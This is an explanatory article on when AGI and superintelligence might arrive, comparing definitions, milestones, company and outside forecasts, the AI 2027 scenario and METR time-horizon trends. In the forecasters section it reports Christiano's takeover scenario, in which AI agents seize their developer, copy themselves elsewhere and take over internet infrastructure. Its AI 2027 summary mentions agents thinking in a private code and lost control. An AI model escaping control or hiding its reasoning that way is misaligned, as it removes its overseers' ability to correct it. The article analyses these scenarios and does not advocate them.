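# When will artificial general intelligence and superintelligence arrive? The forecasts for around 2030 and the case that they overestimate humans and machines

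## What AGI, superintelligence and a timeline mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, whereas narrower AI does one thing well, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every cognitive field. Several heads of AI companies expect one or both by about 2030. Most researchers surveyed give later dates, and some critics think the early forecasts are based on a mistaken idea of intelligence.

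*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research institute RAND, attributes much of the disagreement over dates to different definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think the disagreement would continue even if everyone used the same definition, because colleagues at the same employer, using the same data, still disagree widely.

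### Three meanings of AGI

The most familiar definition of AGI compares machines with the human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI system to match the range and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading empirical model of human intelligence, and adapts the tests that psychologists give people. A system scores from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scores are old by now, but the pattern of results is still instructive. The models did very well on knowledge and very badly on storing long-term memories, a profile that researchers call uneven, or jagged.

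A single score can hide uneven abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages that penalise weak domains increasingly heavily. If a system scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth, its ordinary average is 82%, but its harmonic mean, one of the stricter averages, is 50%. The lower figure seems more accurate when the weak domain is memory, because a person who could form no new memories would struggle in nearly every job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, finds that Hendrycks and colleagues also leave open whether a system may wait for prompts or must act without them.

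OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, a definition that Sarma and colleagues largely adopt. It is attractive because jobs and wages are easier to observe than mental abilities. But nobody has fixed what "most" means or which tasks count. The set of valuable tasks also changes, because a task's share of the economy tends to shrink when machines make it cheap. The valuable work is then whatever machines still cannot do.

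Other researchers put more weight on how fast a system learns something new than on what it can do today. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition should be measurable, and that speed of adaptation to new tasks is. If two systems fill in tax returns equally well, but one learned from a million returns and the other from the handbook, they tie on the definitions by mind or by work, while the one that used the handbook is far ahead on this definition. The practical difficulty is finding tasks that are new to a system trained on much of what people have written.

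"Superintelligence" has a more consistent meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, uses it for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a group of independent forecasters, quantifies "far" by requiring a superintelligence to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. For AI research, the group measures this in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If the best researcher is three above the median, the superintelligent one is nine above it. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine billion billion would rank that high, so no real population is large enough to calibrate the measure. The number is meaningful only if ability can be measured on a single scale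 that extends beyond the best human.

### The milestones on one ladder

Forecasters who need to date something definite tend to replace "AGI" with narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project now rarely uses the term, except to refer loosely to the whole set. Three rows of the table below give the project's own milestones. The coding milestone uses the project's wording from August 2026, and the other two use the November wording in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The limits on computing power come from the 2025 model. The last two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The remaining row gives the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel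 (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions).

| Milestone | What it takes | Physical work? | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | No | 1% of the company's computing power |
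| AGI as LEAP defines it | Beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of remote jobs |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
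| Full automation of labour | Machines could be built to do every occupation better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |

The Superhuman AI Researcher differs from the Automated Coder in its research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is much broader. In the 2025 model, it must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

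The order of the rungs is only approximate. LEAP's AGI needs less skill than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but it must be on sale and must succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that a laboratory kept to itself could therefore reach the higher rung and miss the lower one. HLMI and full automation of labour are at the top because they include manual work. Even a superintelligence would not meet their definitions until it was possible to build robots for jobs such as wiring a house. The robots would not have to be in use, since Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly the same event, but the respondents' median dates for them were 69 years apart.

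Writers also use these terms differently. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used "HLMI" for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a far lower bar than doing every task. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) applies "superintelligence" to a Superhuman AI Researcher, two steps below the point where the AI Futures Project would use the word.

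### A prover of theorems that cannot run an office

An AI system might prove famous theorems but be unable to run a small office for a month, and real trials have shown similar failings. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a near success with some curious failures. In April 2026 its partner in that trial, Andon Labs, put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café, with human staff to do the serving. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent set up the electricity, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. It also reports that in about a month the café took only $5,700 in sales while the agent spent over $16,000, including set-up costs, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that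 no dish contained. An Andon employee blamed the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, because the agent lost track of old orders once they fell outside that limit.

Some other trials went better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra ended with $15,515 on average. According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic's vending machine grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. But *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the newest trial with real money, three leading models started five businesses each and all fifteen lost money. The model with the smallest average loss sold nothing. One of the ventures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a seller of funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. However, many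 sound human businesses would also be losing money after three days, so the café is the fairer comparison.

The theorem-prover fails the well-educated-adult test, which requires matching such an adult across the whole range of abilities. It very probably fails the test of economically valuable work too, because most jobs require keeping track of things for weeks. Its proofs don't show whether it learns fast, but a system that is no better at office work after a month does not seem to.

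An AI too forgetful to manage an office would not reach HLMI or full automation of labour on the ladder, because neither definition allows exceptions. It would not meet LEAP's definition of AGI either, because managing an office is a mainly non-physical occupation and failing at one such occupation is enough to rule a system out. Top-Expert-Dominating AI allows people to keep 5% of remote jobs, but the same forgetfulness would make the AI fail at many other jobs too, so it would not reach that level or superintelligence.

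The same system might still reach the bottom two rungs of the ladder. It might well be an Automated Coder, because a machine can often check code, as it can check a proof. It might even be a Superhuman AI Researcher, if it can choose good experiments and sustain a long project. An AI company could then use the system to build its successor even if it failed every definition of AGI, so the bottom two rungs matter more to the forecasts than the label "AGI".

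### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a defined milestone, which has to be a single event. Mowshowitz separates, among others, the time until a capability exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

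The invented forecast below spreads its probability over the years. Its first two columns of figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year, no slowdown | Chance by the end of that year, no slowdown | Chance by the end of that year, with a slowdown | Plain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% | 6% | 20% |
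| 2029 | 12% | 38% | 10% | 30% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% | 15% | 37% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% | 20% | 44% |
| 2032 | 4% | 58% | 25% | 48% |
| 2033 | 4% | 62% | 30% | 52% |
| Later or never | 38% | | | |

With no slowdown, the most likely single year of arrival (the mode) is 2028, while the year by which arrival is as likely as not (the median) is 2031. The median is later because arrival can't happen before today, so the early probability is concentrated in a few years, while the rest is spread over later decades and includes the chance that it never happens. Although 2028 is the most likely year, the forecast chance of arrival by the end of it is therefore only 26%.

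Several newspapers have confused modal and median forecasts. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still his modal year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. The newspapers later compared that modal year with the output of a new model run with median settings, and reported a large shift to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

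The last column of the table brings the slowdown in. Suppose the forecaster thinks a deliberate slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The plain forecast weights the two cases:

P(by year *t*) = 0.7 × P(by *t*, if no slowdown) + 0.3 × P(by *t*, if slowdown)

For 2031 that gives 0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 44%, and the median moves from 2031 to 2033. Many published dates are conditional. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about whether its dates were, and its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they called for such a slowdown in the same post. If the companies took that advice, the forecast would not be wrong, because the condition it depends on would not have been met.

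Late forecasts can also be conditional. The median LEAP expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but only on condition that most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert rates that condition 80% likely. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50 divided by 80), which happens around 2057 if one treats the panel's medians as a single person's forecast.

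### The claim in two steps

The case for early dates rests on two claims. The first is that AGI, or at least AI that can do AI research, will arrive soon. The second is that superintelligence will follow soon after, because such AI will develop better AI, which will be better still at AI research. This process is called recursive self-improvement. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the second. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available.

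Critics object to the claim in three ways. Some argue, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* does, that human intelligence is not general, so "human-level general intelligence" does not describe anything a machine could achieve. Others deny that intelligence is a single scale, so a machine might not become "far above the best human" at everything just by getting steadily smarter. A third group accepts that both goals are meaningful but disputes the dates, because today's machines and the people building them are less capable than the forecasts assume.

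## Who forecasts superintelligence around 2030, and what they predict

The early dates come from the people who run AI companies and from a small group of outside forecasters, some of whom used to work for those companies. Their forecasts sound alike but are about different milestones, and several of the forecasters moved their dates by years during 2026.

### The heads of the AI companies

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had also written that his company was aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but this was a goal, not a forecast.

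Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts AGI at about 2030, give or take a year. Even the most confident member of the AI Futures Project gave a wider range in August 2026 for an Automated Coder, a much easier milestone, with more than three years between his 10% and 90% dates. But Hassabis gives no probability for his range, so he could think AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving within it or is nearly certain to.

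Anthropic gives the earliest date, predicting what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, lists what such AI could do, based on a description by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. For example, it could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might not be enough computing power to automate them all at once, but there would be enough for perhaps a quarter or more of that work in America. Under Redwood's lenient test, the prediction would be clearly false if AI is obviously incapable of everything on the list at the start of July 2027, which is seven months away.

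Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. Having both a probability and a deadline makes his forecast easier to check than most. But Clark is forecasting a process rather than a level of ability, so an AI system could be building its own successor by then and still be far from superintelligence.

Elon Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that checks public predictions, counts that forecast as missed. "Smarter than any human" is hard to grade, since the AI of 2025 knew more facts than any person but could not run a small shop at a profit. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the company leaders as a group were only slightly too optimistic over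 the past 18 months.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Several outside forecasters moved to earlier dates in November 2026. One was Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Early in the year, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

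Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He still thinks models learn too poorly on the job to replace office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office jobs, and on the automated researchers then fixing the models' weaknesses.

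Paul Christiano gives the most alarming estimate of the group. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, by November 2027, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, but he gave the estimate as a private citizen. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself elsewhere and takes over infrastructure that runs on the internet. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano stresses how uncertain the dates are.

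Christiano also sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if the companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That estimate has no date, so it does not mean a 50% chance of disaster within the year.

Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious about 2027, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He agrees that dates should move earlier, but he thinks many people are only now reacting to evidence they should have taken in months ago. He also worries that some of them now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about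 2028, a change behind the report *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave his latest forecasts on 27 November, in a conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, but may take until 2028 or 2029. He puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. These forecasts are milder than Patel (2026) suggests in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which introduces Kokotajlo as someone who expects superintelligence next year.

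Erdil doubts that AI can keep making itself much better without more computing power and real-world data, and his median for full automation is 2040. He still expects that by next year AI will beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men say that the gap between 20% and 50% matters less than it seems, because either figure is high enough to need a plan.

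These forecasts are not independent. Most of the new dates followed a report in early November by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on large parts of his essay. Because several people moved to earlier dates in the same fortnight for the same reason, their changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

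| Forecaster | As of | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Unclear |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | About 2030, give or take a year | Unclear |
| Anthropic, under Amodei | 2025 | Powerful AI | By early 2027 | Unclear |
| Clark | 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | Unclear |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Unclear |
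| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Unclear |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
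| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Yes |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Unclear |

### Few of the dates are for superintelligence

Altman and Hassabis forecast AGI. Clark, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project, in the first of its two forecasts, predict the automation of AI research, which a system could achieve without being an AGI. Anthropic's "powerful AI" is similar to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because both would have to do nearly all remote office work.

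Patel's essay is subtitled "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030". But AI that is at least as good as the best experts in every field is roughly a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, while superintelligence in the stricter sense has to outperform those experts by a wide margin. Christiano's estimate comes closest to the stricter sense, and he thinks the event is unlikely within his one-year limit. So "superintelligence by 2030" is usually a forecast of something less, combined with the assumption that an AI able to do AI research will quickly produce superintelligence in the stricter sense.

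The AI Futures Project's two November figures depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose one of its authors gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% chance, the bottom of the group's range. An AI that beats top experts at everything also beats them at AI research, so the author must think that in more than half of the cases where the first arrives by then (35 divided by 60), the second does too. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to this step. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but he points out that they concern automating AI research and provide no evidence on whether AI would then master other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

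The condition in the last column also matters, because several of these forecasters are trying to bring about a slowdown. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out a five-part plan for AI legislation, and Anthropic has already taken some steps by itself, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197*. To get the overall chance of an event, readers have to lower the figures marked "Yes". For example, if a slowdown has a 30% chance and would rule out superintelligence for the year, Christiano's 33% becomes about 23%.

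### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved decades earlier before most people heard of them. According to a history published by the AI Futures Project, his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 at the end of 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competition record, had a median of 2060 in 2021, when he thought that people who go into AI are biased towards early dates. By April 2025 his median was 2031.

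In that month the two of them published *AI 2027* with Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They had run about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, and a series of AI systems that each help to build the next. The fourth, Agent-4, is a Superhuman AI Researcher and arrives in September 2027, with 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human thinking speed. The story then splits into one ending in which the companies keep racing and lose control, and another in which they slow down.

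At the launch, a post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described the story, in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. It gave the other authors' medians as later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Their dates then changed as follows.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
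| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

During 2025 both men moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than in the story. Lifland moved his forecast after correcting errors in the group's first model, and again when the group's new AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, gave later dates.

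In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving its forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier and its forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a similar amount. The main reason was faster growth in the length of coding task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every five and a half months, and he now put it at four. He also cut the task length that an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests on his judgement, and at a steady doubling time of four months it accounts for about six months of the shift.

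The group said its August forecast moved the dates only slightly, but the forecast also shows how uncertain its members were. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave 10% and 90% dates as well as medians for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All three had seen the same evidence and used the same model. Lifland set his date later than the model's in case it had undiscovered faults. His reason was that in 2025 the old model had put a superhuman coder at December 2028 while he had said 2030, and he now thought his own date looked better.

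In August, Lifland did not expect even an Automated Coder, which needs no research taste, until 2030. By November, he and his colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report was the biggest cause of the change. The group concluded from it that AI had already made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

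The authors tried several ways of turning this into a date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they admit there may be errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. They also looked for the reason their model had been so wrong but found no firm answer, which makes the November dates hard to rely on. The surprise is a good reason to expect earlier dates than before, but the most precise new date comes from the model that failed to predict it.

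### What the newspapers got wrong

Most of the public heard about only one of these revisions, the move to later dates in the winter of 2025–26. The AI Futures Project found several errors in the coverage. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The *Washington Post* mixed up modal and median years by comparing Kokotajlo's old modal year for one milestone with his new medians for a superhuman coder and for AGI. Four publications, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, attributed the date on the front page of the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings at the time.

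Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved later by two to three years, and Lifland's by three to four. This is a fair comparison because it uses the same person, milestone and kind of figure each time. The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had moved later. The project accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year. It wrote to every publication, and the only one that answered denied making a mistake.

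### Gary Marcus's criticism of AI 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, thinks the scenario persuades people by storytelling. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it a work of fiction, although he respects its authors and shares their wish for more caution. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. The scenario gives no probabilities for its individual steps or for other futures. Marcus supposes, to be generous, that it needs eight independent things to happen and that each has a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then about 4 in 100 billion.

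He also objects that the story leaves out how anyone builds the later systems. Agent-2 learns continuously and Agent-3 thinks in a private code with a better memory, yet researchers had worked on both problems for years with little success. Synthetic training data works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to produce it for questions such as the course of a war. Marcus praises the appendix on superhuman coding, but notes that only one of the three forecasters consulted for it gave even a 50% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027, and that all three allowed for much later dates.

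The introduction to *AI 2027* calls its story one of many possible futures. It says that concrete predictions reveal questions that vague ones hide, and let people check years later who was right. Its authors offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. In November 2025 they added a note at the top saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. They have since published full probability distributions for their main milestones, though not for the political events in the plot.

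Marcus's arithmetic applies to the exact story, including an ending in which tame, human-like creatures have replaced humanity by 2035. It doesn't apply to the arrival of superintelligence, which could happen in many other ways. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that was excellent at AI research would make most of the later technical steps more likely. His objection to the dates is stronger. He argued that each late step would delay everything after it, and this has happened to some extent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later put it at 75%.

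He was also right that a vivid story could mislead readers about how likely it was, as the newspapers' mistakes showed. But his own view of the dates was closer to the authors' than his tone suggests. He highly doubted that AGI would arrive within three years but said he could not promise it would take more than ten. Lifland's median forecast at the time was six years away.

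## The argument from measured trends to human-level AI

Forecasters who expect AGI by about 2030 usually start by extending a trend. Their argument has three premises: AI's capabilities have grown at a steady rate for years, the causes of that growth will last until about 2030, and growth at that rate would by then produce AI that does human-level work. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence or on AI speeding up its own development, although such a speed-up would make AGI arrive sooner.

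### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times gives the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

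P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/*b*). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a factor of about 5.5, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

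An AI with a two-hour horizon may do some two-hour tasks reliably, others only sometimes and others never. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The task times are measured on people new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the project would need less time, so METR warns against assuming that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of that employee's work.

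### How fast the horizon doubles

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised the test in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On the new test, the long-run doubling time stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

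| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the old results for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two versions cover mostly the same models, so the choice of tasks explains much of the difference. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

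Estimates from the summer of 2025 gave a slower recent pace. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 before that. He had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by that August because companies were greatly expanding one kind of training, but no large jump had occurred.

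Part of the speed may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

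The horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and much of that growth was on the easy stretch. Growth did not slow afterwards, though all of it was on the harder stretch. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months to reach 5 hours 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

METR's newest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

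### Whether progress has sped up

A shorter doubling time in recent years could mean that progress has accelerated, or it could be peculiar to one test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked four measures: Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

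Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only and scored its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to the rest. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which was too little to reveal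 a modest acceleration.

If two straight lines describe the trend correctly, progress sped up once, when the companies changed their methods, and has been steady since. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The newest horizon results fit a single speed-up better, because their doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024, though the tasks are different. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the report that moved so many forecasts in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as evidence of a further speed-up.

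It was already clear in the spring that a change is hard to spot as it happens. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's own index but looked roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's index. He thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. He expected Mythos to have an 80% horizon of about six hours. The frontier's 80% horizon that spring was 3 hours 6 minutes, about half his estimate but three times the one hour he gave for Claude Opus 4.6.

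### From three hours to a working year

The number of doublings needed to reach a target length is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the starting horizon. A working month is about 167 hours, or about 54 times the 3.1-hour horizon, so reaching it takes 5.75 doublings. The table also covers a working year of 2,000 hours, and repeats both calculations starting from the November 2026 horizon of one working week, taken as 40 hours. That newer figure is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline number.

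| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | At one every 4 months | At one every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 6 minutes (80%), spring 2026 | Working month | 5.75 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 3 hours 6 minutes (80%), spring 2026 | Working year | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |
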